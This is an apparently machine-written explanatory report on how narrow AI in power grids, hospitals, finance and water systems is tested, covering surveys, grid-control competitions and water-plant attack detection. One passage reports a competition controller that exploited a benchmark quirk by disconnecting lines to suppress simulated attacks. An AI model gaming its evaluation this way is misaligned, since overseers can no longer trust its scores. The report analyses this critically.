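# Has narrow AI in critical infrastructure been reliably evaluated?

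## Narrow AI in infrastructure and what a reliable evaluation would show

Power companies, hospitals, banks, water utilities and transport operators use narrow AI, meaning models built and used for one task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting tomorrow's electricity demand, spotting a fault on a line or keeping a vehicle in its lane. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can be used for many tasks their developers did not specifically build them for. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm safety, health or the economy, including power, water, transport, health care, finance and communications.

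An evaluation of a narrow model is reliable if its result predicts how the model will perform when people depend on it. A high score alone doesn't show this, because the model may have been tested under much easier conditions. Narrow models in critical infrastructure have often been tested well enough to justify relying on them in ordinary conditions, at least for accuracy on the task. Public evidence is limited on how they perform when several connected systems fail at the same time, which is when a wrong output can do the most harm.

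The distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US scientific advisory body, describes foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A demand forecaster adapted from one would have a narrow use even though the underlying model was general-purpose. Researchers have proposed such adaptations for power grids, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution.

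A narrow model has an advantage in testing because an evaluator can at least try to write down the range of conditions it will face. How much this helps depends heavily on the size of the model's input. A demand-forecasting model may take in a few dozen numbers, while a camera produces so many pixels that, as the National Academies point out, every image lies far from every other, and it becomes hard to define what the training data cover.

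### Four typical uses

In advisory use, a person acts on the model's output, while in closed-loop use the output changes the equipment directly. The person in advisory use can catch an error if they have enough time and an independent way to check the output.

Load forecasting, the prediction of electricity demand, is mostly advisory. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment and large power plants can take hours to start, so grid operators use forecasts to decide in advance which plants to run. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives its operators recommendations. A forecast that is too high wastes money on unneeded plants, while one that is too low leaves too little capacity ready. Stewart and colleagues list imbalances and reserve shortfalls among the results.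 Human review is a weaker check here than it sounds, because operators have little besides other forecasts to compare tomorrow's forecast with.

Where engineers have labeled examples of past faults, they train a fault-detection model to recognize them; where they don't, they train it on normal sensor readings and have it flag outliers. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the IEEE's committee on protective relays (PSRC), lists neural-network detection of high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults, often caused by a fallen wire on dry ground, draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay. If the model only raises an alarm, a wrong location sends a crew to dig in the wrong place. If it sits inside a relay that disconnects lines, a missed fault leaves a live wire on the ground, and a false detection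 cuts off a healthy line. Stewart and colleagues warn that wrong decisions in protective relaying could lead to cascading outages.

Control of voltage or network layout is the clearest closed-loop case on a grid, although operators can also approve each action. A model adjusts voltage regulators and inverters (the devices that connect solar panels and batteries), or it opens and closes switches to route power around damage. Raising the voltage in one district affects neighboring ones, and the grid can become unstable if many devices respond in the same way at once. Utilities are still cautious about full autonomy. Stewart and colleagues cite one exception, a system at Entergy Louisiana that automatically isolates problems and reroutes power. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes. Those figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without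 the system, and they don't show how much harm a wrong rerouting would do.

The same white paper ranks grid applications by how bad the consequences would be if someone attacked or corrupted the model. Predictive maintenance ranks lowest, fault location is moderate to high, and autonomous grid control ranks highest. These are expert judgments, and the paper cautions that each application's ranking will vary with how a utility integrates it. The order still makes sense, because a wrong output can affect equipment more directly in the higher-ranked applications.

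The standard scale for driving automation runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, with full automation everywhere. At Level 1 the software controls steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 driver may disengage but has to take over on request, and a Level 4 vehicle needs no intervention within a defined domain. From Level 1 upward the system is closed-loop, meaning its output moves the vehicle. How ready anyone is to correct that output depends on the level, and if the software misses a pedestrian, there is a second or two at best to do so.

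The National Academies contrast the error rates accepted in image recognition with those in safety engineering. An error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, counts as excellent, while safety standards include techniques that allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below one in a billion. The ratio between the two figures is not a crash risk, because they measure different things and a camera records the same pedestrian in many successive frames. But the National Academies consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. Designers therefore have to build vehicles that stay safe when perception is uncertain, so evaluators have to test the vehicle as well as the classifier.

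### How one wrong output becomes several failures

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can go wrong, and a single model has several. A load forecast can be too low in extreme cold, or it can be wrong because a dead sensor transmits a zero and the software treats it as a measurement. Testing the forecast in extreme cold does not show how the software handles a dead sensor.

Many failure modes come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Data centers are currently causing such a shift in electricity demand. Their use depends on computing work rather than the weather or time of day, so the relationships a forecasting model learned from older data fit a shrinking share of demand. According to the National Academies, a learned model can't be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training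 data. Existing methods also have difficulty determining whether a new input falls outside that coverage, so an operator may get a bad forecast with no sign that it is less reliable than earlier ones.

A common-mode failure occurs when several units fail at once from a shared cause, such as the same model, data or supplier. Suppose ten utilities of equal size each have a typical forecast error of 10%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the region is 10% divided by the square root of ten, or about 3.2%. If all ten buy the same model and it has a weakness in cold weather, the errors don't cancel in cold weather and the regional forecast is typically off by 10%. Testing one utility's forecast gives the same result in both cases.

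Coupling is a dependence between systems in which a change in one quickly changes another. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each helps cause the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two separate properties determine how exposed a system is to accidents of this kind.

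Perrow's theory distinguishes two properties of systems, tight coupling and complex interaction. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, often because the parts share a component or feed back on each other. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, illustrates the difference with a dam and a university. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when one part fails the others follow, and everyone understands why. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since a substitute can teach a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

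Three Mile Island involved a combination of four failures, three of which had happened before. By Perrow's account, operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. Hospitals may belong in the same category as nuclear plants. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

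Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, though rare. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic. They agree with him that extra safety devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But they object that he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also simplify or decouple a system, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Perrow's encyclopedia entry also lists redesign among the remedies, so the remaining disagreement is over how often a simpler design can do the same job at an acceptable cost.

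Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can also arise from interactions between parts that have not failed, which matters more for AI. For example, two voltage controllers may each pass every test on their own but keep undoing each other's corrections once installed on the same line.

Narrow AI can increase or decrease both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Closed-loop control tightens coupling by removing the delay in which a person might have stepped in, and a widely sold model adds complexity by creating a hidden connection between otherwise unrelated companies. But a good forecast loosens coupling by giving operators time to prepare. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that testing the model in isolation can't answer.

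### Five levels of evaluation

Stewart and colleagues note that there is no standardized way to test whether AI is safe to deploy on the grid under all scenarios. The tests that developers, laboratories and operators run fall into roughly five levels.

1. An offline test runs the model on recorded data, and its output changes nothing. It can establish average accuracy over the conditions in the record, and it allows a fair comparison of two models on identical inputs. It leaves out whatever the record lacks, which is usually the rare events: a utility with only a dozen transformer failures on file has little to train on, let alone to test with. It also can't show what happens after someone acts on the output.

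2. In a simulation the output acts on a modeled system, so the evaluator can disconnect lines and shut down plants at will and watch the consequences. The result is only as good as the simulator. Stewart and colleagues put accumulated simulation inaccuracies at around 10%, and they warn that simulated data often leave out edge cases that the researcher did not think of. If developers also trained the model on that simulator, the test repeats the blind spots of the training.

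3. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real devices to a simulated system in real time. It can expose delays and faults in the equipment that a pure simulation assumes away. A battery controller that has to respond within one second is useless if its data take five seconds to arrive, however accurate the model. The grid on the other side is still simulated, and the bench usually holds only a few devices.

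4. External validation in use means that people other than the developer test the model in real operation, at a place where it was not built. This can establish whether accuracy carries over to other equipment and other customers, and whether staff follow the advice, ignore it or lean on it too much. A trial in "shadow mode", in which the model runs beside the operators without influencing them, gets only part of the way: the inputs are real, but nobody acts on the output. Both leave out any emergency that doesn't happen to occur during the trial, and rare failures need far longer observation than most trials allow.

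5. A test of the whole system while its neighbors are failing includes the model, the equipment, the operators and the systems they depend on, with several of them degraded together. It can establish whether individually manageable failures combine into an unmanageable one, and whether staff can still run the system after they switch the model off. It leaves out the combinations that nobody thought to include.

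The first four methods differ mainly in how much of the test is real, while the fifth, the whole-system test, differs in how much of the world it includes. Nobody will cause a large blackout to test a forecaster, so evaluators will normally run a whole-system test with linked simulators, real devices and operators in an exercise. The test therefore has the weaknesses of those methods.

Perrow's argument also implies that a whole-system test can miss failures nobody has imagined. The designers of Three Mile Island had not conceived of a reaction between zirconium and water, so they could not have put it in a test plan. Dulac and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Likewise, an evaluator can test the fallback by removing the model in the middle of a bad scenario, without knowing what would make the model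 fail.

### A yearly average and one bad day

If a load forecast had an error of 10% in 24 hours of the year and a mean error of 2% in the rest, its mean error for the year would be about 2.02%. The 24 hours would add only 8 × 24 / 8,760, or about 0.02 percentage points. Most people who read an accuracy table would not notice the difference, and if the test year were mild, the mean would not rise at all.

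Those 24 hours may fall during a cold snap. Suppose demand reaches 60,000 megawatts, the forecast was 54,000, and operators hold 6,000 megawatts of plant in reserve. The reserve just covers the forecast error. If the forecast were right but the cold disabled 6,000 megawatts of power plants, the reserve would cover that too. But the cold can cause both in the same hours, as in a real winter storm, and then the grid is 6,000 megawatts short and operators have to cut off a tenth of the demand.

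Choosing a model by its average error can also lead to the wrong choice. A rival forecast with an error of 2.1% in every hour of the year, including the cold snap, has a worse average than the one at 2.02%, but in the same emergency it would leave the grid short by 1,260 megawatts instead of 6,000.

Pass marks have a similar weakness. Stewart and colleagues recommend that utilities start with shadow trials, then have humans approve each action, and move to closed-loop automation only after the model has met clear criteria, such as its recommendations proving correct 99% of the time. A model that gave wrong advice throughout the 24-hour cold snap but was right for the rest of the year would still pass, because 24 hours is only 0.27% of a year.

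Safety engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A mean error gives every hour the same weight, so it doesn't reflect severity. An offline evaluation can capture some of the severity by reporting errors separately for the coldest, hottest and highest-demand hours, and by stating whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Direction matters because a forecast that is 10% too high in a cold snap only adds expense, while one that is too low can lead to a power shortage. One utility's records still won't show whether neighboring utilities' forecasts missed in the same direction, or how many power plants would have been running.

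## Surveys and inventories of where AI is used and whether it is tested

Gaps in testing matter more if many organizations already rely on narrow models without checking them first. Surveys provide partial data on use and testing at American hospitals and British financial firms. The useful sources on power companies mostly describe particular applications.

The hospital figures come from a questionnaire on information technology that the American Hospital Association sends to the chief executive of every US hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the federal health technology office that funds the questionnaire. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate the financial sector, have run four surveys of AI. Two reports titled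 *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* cover the third survey (Bank of England, 2024) and the fourth, from October 2026 (Bank of England, 2026). *AI In Financial Services* (Legal 500, 2026), an article from a legal directory, summarizes the fourth.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as AI | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, March to August 2023 | 2,547 hospitals, a response rate of 58% | A statistical or machine-learning model that scores or classifies individuals, working with the electronic patient record | 66% |
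| US hospitals, April to September 2024 | 2,253 hospitals, a response rate of 51% | The same | 71% |
| UK finance, 2024 | 118 firms (the methodology section gives no response rate) | Any machine simulation of human intelligence, including learning and decision-making | 75% |
| UK finance, 2026 | 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey | AI and machine learning, with a different scope of questions from 2024 | 86% |

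### Hospitals

The hospital definition covers risk scores from ordinary statistical regression as well as newer techniques. But it fits narrow AI well, because the model has to predict something about an individual, such as whether a patient will deteriorate or miss an appointment. About nine in ten hospitals with such models use them to predict the risks or likely course of inpatients. Use for billing grew fastest, from 36% of these hospitals in 2023 to 61% in 2024. A wrong output in billing usually costs money rather than harming a patient.

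In 2024, 82% of the hospitals using predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 74% had evaluated at least some for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients. After installation, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some. Fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models, at 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring after installation.

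Nong and colleagues reported lower rates of testing in *Health Affairs* in 2025. They analyzed the 2023 survey answers of 2,425 hospitals and found that 61% of those with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. The hospitals ran these checks on their own data, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Compared with the federal figures of 82% and 74% for 2024, these results suggest that testing rose sharply within one year.

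Most of that increase probably comes from a difference in counting. Chang and colleagues report that in 2023, 63% of hospitals that used models had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, which nearly matches what Nong and colleagues found. Another 17% had checked only some or a few for accuracy, and 29% for bias. The share checking all or most models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, a clear improvement if the two samples are comparable. But the response rate fell between the surveys, and hospitals that test their models may be more willing to answer questions about testing. The researchers weighted the answers by size, ownership and similar traits, which wouldn't correct for that difference in willingness.

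The "all or most" category also doesn't show which models a hospital checked. A hospital with twenty models could check eleven billing and scheduling tools, skip the nine that predict which patients will deteriorate, and still be counted in the better group.

Few hospitals said they had not tested their models. On accuracy, 15% answered "don't know", leaving only about 3% that reported no evaluation. On bias, 21% didn't know and about 5% reported none. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, but only 41% of hospitals listed IT staff among those accountable for evaluating the models, so some checks may have taken place without the respondent's knowledge. It is still a bad sign when a hospital's chief information officer can't say whether anyone has tested its models.

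Local testing also varied with who supplied the models. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, 52% had models from other outside developers and 50% had built some themselves. Hospitals with in-house models were more likely to report local testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Local testing was therefore less common with models from electronic records companies, the most widespread source.

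One records vendor served 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals that gave usable answers about AI in 2024, and 90% of its customers used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Many of those customers may run the same model, which would leave them exposed to the same fault, but the published figures don't show how many share a model.

More reassuringly, the hospitals least able to test predictive AI have so far also been the slowest to adopt it. Hospitals that belong to a larger system were more likely than independent ones both to use it (86% against 37%) and to report evaluating it locally.

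Local accuracy checks are valuable, but accuracy checks, bias checks and monitoring all assess one model at a time. They do not cover what happens to a risk score when the laboratory system stops sending results, or when the emergency department is so full that nobody has time to question the score.

### Banks and other financial firms

The finance surveys cover a much wider mix of technology. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and suits narrow tasks such as scoring a loan application. It made up 32% of reported uses, while foundation models made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI, which produces text, code or images, accounted for 56% of reported systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Foundation models and generative AI don't match exactly as categories,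 but the shift is large. The rise in adoption from 75% to 86% is therefore weak evidence of growth in narrow AI.

AI adoption in 2024 was lowest in the group that most resembles infrastructure. In that group, 57% of payment firms, exchanges and similar companies used AI, compared with 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks. These percentages are based on few firms. The sample included 19 insurers, 18 of which used AI, and the payments group and two other groups together made up the remaining 31 firms.

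In the 2024 survey, firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, the nearest equivalent in finance to closed-loop use. According to the Bank of England, 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone but refers critical or ambiguous ones to a person. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

The 2026 results also include a figure of 2%, which is the share of firms whose AI agents have broad autonomy. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps toward a goal. The figure counts firms rather than uses, and it excludes the older kind of model that blocks a suspicious card payment without human approval, so its match with the earlier 2% does not show that nothing had changed.

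In 2024, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers. A bank can still test a fraud model well without knowing how it works inside, by comparing its alerts with confirmed frauds, but partial understanding makes it harder to predict which unusual conditions would cause the model to fail.

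Among firms using AI in 2024, 88% reported monitoring accuracy or closely related scores, and 72% reported monitoring robustness and stability. A firm could reasonably report monitoring robustness and stability if it only checks that a model's scores don't drift from month to month, so the 72% may include firms that don't stress-test their models.

In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business or its customers. For the highly material purchased systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, Legal 500 reports, though some of these firms may also run their own tests. Controls on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards. A firm that follows this pattern could miss a later distribution shift.

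In its own contact with firms, the FCA also observed that some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. These observations do not include percentages.

In the same survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest providers of AI models over the internet accounted for 54%. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans, as Lewis Silkin notes. An exit plan sets out how to leave a supplier, possibly over several months, so testing one is a weaker test than removing a model in the middle of a crisis. It is still the closest of these survey results to a test of the fallback.

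### Power companies

Stewart and colleagues distinguish four ways for a utility to adopt AI. A utility can build its own model, buy a model, or buy a tool or install a field device with a model inside. Many utilities combine several of these.

Their examples show how much the routes differ. Dairyland Power Cooperative built VoltWrite, a private generative AI system, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives, so one utility's internal project becomes a purchase for others. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses. California's grid operator is piloting a vendor's AI assistant that helps staff sort through outage reports. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding Nvidia processors to its platform so that a model can run in the meter itself, where it could forecast local load, optimize voltage and detect faults. The platform supports more than 13 million devices, so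 such models could spread widely, but that figure is not the number of meters already running them.

According to the same white paper, large utilities can try several products on their own testbeds or with research institutions, and they manage risk in more structured ways. Small ones often lack the freedom to experiment and the bargaining power to get a vendor to change its product. Many will adopt AI tools anyway, because they don't want to miss the savings. Stewart and colleagues add that many small utilities, which face lighter regulation, have moved quickly to cloud services "and likely AI". If they are right, the power sector differs from hospitals, where smaller and less well-resourced organizations have been slower to adopt AI. But "likely" is a guess, so it is still unclear whether the least tested models are rare or common.

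ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, described two forecasting tools in use as of August 2025. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. The usual forecast is the average of seven models. ERCOT also runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions.

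A third tool was still in development, although the white paper introduces market anomaly detection as already deployed. The tool looks for errors in the data that enter ERCOT's dispatch software, which sets how much each power plant should produce. Bad input data had caused most of the pricing anomalies that staff found, and the existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months. ERCOT describes the early results as promising.

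ERCOT's table of potential applications is much longer, with 14 entries that range from locating the source of power oscillations to predicting which planned power plants will get built. One would warn operators when the weather makes a large forecast error more likely, and another would predict unplanned power plant outages. In a cold snap, these two would be among the most valuable models on the list and among the hardest to test. ERCOT calls its assessments of all 14 preliminary. It says adoption has been slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust recommendations they can't interpret and partly because few of its staff are ready to develop machine-learning applications.

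### Why nobody can add these figures up

Suppose nine of ten utilities use a chatbot to draft emails, and the tenth uses a model to adjust voltage on a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood. All ten would answer yes to a survey question about whether they use AI, so reported adoption would be 100%. Only one has a model that can damage equipment or cut off customers, but the result would be the same if all ten did.

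The surveys also count different things. The hospital survey counts hospitals, while the finance surveys sometimes count firms and sometimes uses or systems. In 2024 the median financial firm had nine uses of AI, but the median large international bank had 49. By 2026 the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. A percentage of systems therefore largely reflects a few big companies, while a percentage of firms gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank.

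Estimates of AI adoption can depend mainly on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The Bank of England and the FCA had found 75% a few months earlier. Both figures can be right, because the official survey included real estate, while 50 of the 118 firms in the regulators' survey were UK banks and building societies. Firm size also matters, since adoption among large firms across the economy was more than double that among small ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes a broader University of Cambridge report in which more than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI "to some level", wording that would include a firm with a single pilot project.

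Adding up the answers on testing would be even less meaningful. A hospital that compared a risk score with last year's patient outcomes and one that ran the model silently on its wards for six months have both "evaluated for accuracy". If a hundred hospitals each run the first kind of check on the same vendor's model, they learn a lot about how it performs on different patients but nothing about what it does when the patient-records system fails.

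### Water, transport and the attempt at a cross-sector picture

None of these surveys or inventories covers water utilities or transport operators, so they don't show how many of those organizations use narrow AI or how many test it. *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project description from the policy research organization RAND Europe, mentions predictive maintenance, infrastructure monitoring, demand forecasting and operational decisions as uses of AI across sectors such as energy and water, but gives no counts.

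RAND Europe is running the project with the UK government's AI Security Institute. It starts from the problem that there is "limited visibility" of where and how infrastructure operators deploy AI, how dependent they have become on it, and whether they could recover if it failed. Evidence is scattered across sectors, and no method for monitoring these risks is widely used.

RAND Europe is developing a monitoring framework to fill that gap. The researchers are using detailed evidence from energy and water and additional analysis of food and telecommunications, but they do not cover transport. They combine desk research with interviews, surveys and scenario exercises, and hold workshops in which operators and regulators check whether the framework would work in practice. RAND Europe's description of the project includes no measurements from the framework.

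The framework has three parts: exposure, or how much AI an operator uses; sources of fragility, which could include dependence on one vendor or the loss of staff who know how to do the job by hand; and the maturity of the operator's safeguards. Existing surveys are strongest on exposure. The finance surveys also provide some information on fragility through their questions about suppliers, and the hospital survey provides some on safeguards through its questions about evaluation. To connect the three, a survey would have to ask, for each model, what equipment or decision it controls, who supplies it, when someone last tested it and under what conditions, and how long the operator could manage without it. Many operators would have trouble answering, judging by the hospital technology chiefs who didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy.

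## Tests of single models on recorded data and in simulators

Surveys can show that someone evaluated a model, but they rarely describe the test. Published research gives more detail. Most of it tests one model at a time, on recorded data or in a simulator. The best-documented work includes a series of competitions to control a simulated power grid and many papers on detecting attacks on a small water-treatment plant.

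### Controlling a simulated grid

The French grid operator RTE ran the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Entrants submit an agent, a program that controls the grid step by step. Many train it by reinforcement learning, where it tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher reward. The competition network grew from 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

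*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), written by the organizers, is the fullest account of the later 2020 competition. Each episode simulates one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step, the agent receives the complete state of the network, including the flow on each line and the electricity produced and consumed at each point.

The agent can reroute power cheaply by changing the grid's topology, either by switching connections inside a substation or by opening and closing lines. It can also tell power plants to produce more or less, which is expensive. There are more than 70,000 switching actions and 40 adjustable generation settings. The agent may try out an action in the simulator before committing to it, but it can't see future line failures.

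A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, so the simulator can produce a cascade. After a line fails, the agent has to wait a few hours before reconnecting it, and the agent can't act on the same equipment too often. The episode ends as soon as any consumer loses supply.

The score for a week is −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for surviving as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for reaching the end. An agent can earn another 20 points by reducing operating costs. The final score is the average over 24 hidden weeks, two from each month. The organizers chose these weeks to cover typical problems such as high demand or high renewable output.

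### An opponent that cuts lines

One track of the 2020 competition tested whether agents could handle shares of renewable energy that were absent from their training. The other, the robustness track, added a simple program, called the opponent, that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. An earlier competition that year had used the same setup without the opponent, so the organizers could run agents under both conditions.

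| Agent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, winner of the robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang, third | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| An earlier Baidu agent that had no opponent in training | 58.21 | 19.10 |

The earlier Baidu agent lost two-thirds of its score when lines began to fail. The top three agents had trained against the opponent, and they also did better than the earlier agent when there was no opponent. Newer training methods may explain some of the difference, since Baidu had changed its approach in the meantime. But the ranking also changed among the top three. The agent that scored best on the undisturbed grid, which a utility testing only on that grid would have picked, scored worst of the three under attack.

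The top three agents all failed to finish the same nine of the 24 weeks in the robustness track, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is higher. Marot and colleagues later judged that two of the nine were nearly impossible with the actions available. The other seven looked feasible, though three of them would probably have required changes in generation as well as switching. No agent earned the extra points for lower costs.

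In one December week, Baidu's agent survived an attack on a very high-voltage line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in combinations that the organizers thought too complex for human operators to study. It then failed after another attack that they thought a human could most probably have handled. But they also list that week as one of two that were nearly impossible, so the comparison with a human is only a rough judgment. They concluded that the agent would be better as an assistant to operators than as an autonomous controller.

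The competition's results also indicate how much machine learning adds. On the renewable-energy track, a simple expert system that ran simulations over a fixed list of 200 switching actions came second, scoring 49.32 against the winner's 51.06.

### AI4REALNET and the 2026 challenge

The main European successor is AI4REALNET, a research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include RTE and the grid operator TenneT (Bessa 2026, *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator).

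AI4REALNET's evaluation plan covers more than survival and cost, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's official summary of the project. Programs tailored to each sector simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and researchers measure how well the AI recovers. The project also has protocols for measuring operators' workload and their trust in the system, and has built a tool that tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. Bessa wrote in February 2026 that the partners planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE that April. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS, the resulting assistant for grid operators, is now open source.

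The project's 2026 challenge used a network with 186 lines and 62 generators, divided into three regions, and an opponent that could attack 22 of the lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-five entry that completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, or 91%. The large improvement over the 2020 results doesn't measure progress, because the network, the opponent and the scoring had all changed.

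The controller in this entry finds promising actions by mathematical optimization, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best, without using a learned decision rule. The team tried learned components in earlier versions. A model that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score, and a model that ranked actions tied with the hand-designed ranking. A model that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team limits its conclusions to the models it tried, but a utility considering a learned controller should at least ask for a comparison with a conventional one.

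The entry also benefited from a quirk in the benchmark. The opponent cancels an attack in a region if any line it could target there is already out of service, so the controller deliberately disconnected one of these lines in each region. In the team's own tests on 764 simulated weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706.

Neither result shows how the controller would handle the benchmark's full schedule of attacks, which is about one every 32 hours in each region, or about 16 a week in total. The version that faced 2,378 attacks averaged about three a week. It still tended to leave a line disconnected after an attack had cut it, which blocked further attacks in that region, though other limits in the benchmark may explain part of the gap.

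The same rule penalized a policy that only reconnected lines. This policy completed 92 of the 764 weeks, compared with 152 for doing nothing, because each reconnection opened the region to attack again. On a real grid, reconnecting a line usually restores useful capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that a different attacker could exploit the loss of spare capacity when lines are kept out of service.

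### A small water plant under attack

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a working, scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that it produces about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, and describes it as one of the most widely used data sources for research on the security of industrial control systems.

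Its best-known data set records 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers attacked it during the other four. Most papers count 36 attacks, though some count 41. The attacks lasted from two minutes to nine hours, according to *DAICS* (2020).

In one attack, researchers lowered a water-level sensor's reading by half a millimeter per second for seven minutes, a total of 210 millimeters. A controller relying on this reading would keep filling a tank that was already full enough. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes another attack, in which the researchers froze a level reading at 700 millimeters and kept the outflow pump running for 20 minutes. The tank could then drain while the display showed a steady level.

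Most of the attacks were simpler than a real emergency would be. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023) sorts the 36 attacks by target, and 26 of them affected a single point in a single stage. Only six affected more than one stage.

Researchers usually train a model on the seven normal days and then run it on the other four. For each moment, the model gives an anomaly score, which is higher the more the readings differ from normal. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model flags that moment as a possible attack. This is an offline test, although the data come from a real physical plant.

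### How a random detector can score 0.96

Researchers commonly grade these models by their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged moments that were part of an attack, and recall is the share of attack moments that the model flagged. F1 is low if either one is low.

For years, most papers adjusted the model's flags before computing F1. They used a rule called point adjustment, which gives a model credit for every moment of an attack if it flags at least one. The argument for the rule is reasonable, since one alarm can be enough for an operator to investigate and find the rest of the attack.

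Suppose a recording has 10,000 time steps and contains one attack of 1,000 steps. A detector that flags 1% of all steps at random will flag about 10 steps during the attack and 90 outside it. If each step is scored separately, its precision is 10 out of 100, or 0.1, and its recall is 10 out of 1,000, or 0.01. Its F1 score is about 0.02, which is appropriately low for random flagging.

Point adjustment turns the 10 correct flags into 1,000. Recall becomes 1, and precision becomes 1,000 out of 1,090, or about 0.92. The F1 score rises to about 0.96. This result hardly depends on luck, because the chance that the detector misses all 1,000 steps of the attack is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

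At one reading a second, this detector would raise 90 false alarms in two and a half hours of normal operation. Operators would probably start to ignore its alarms before the attack began.

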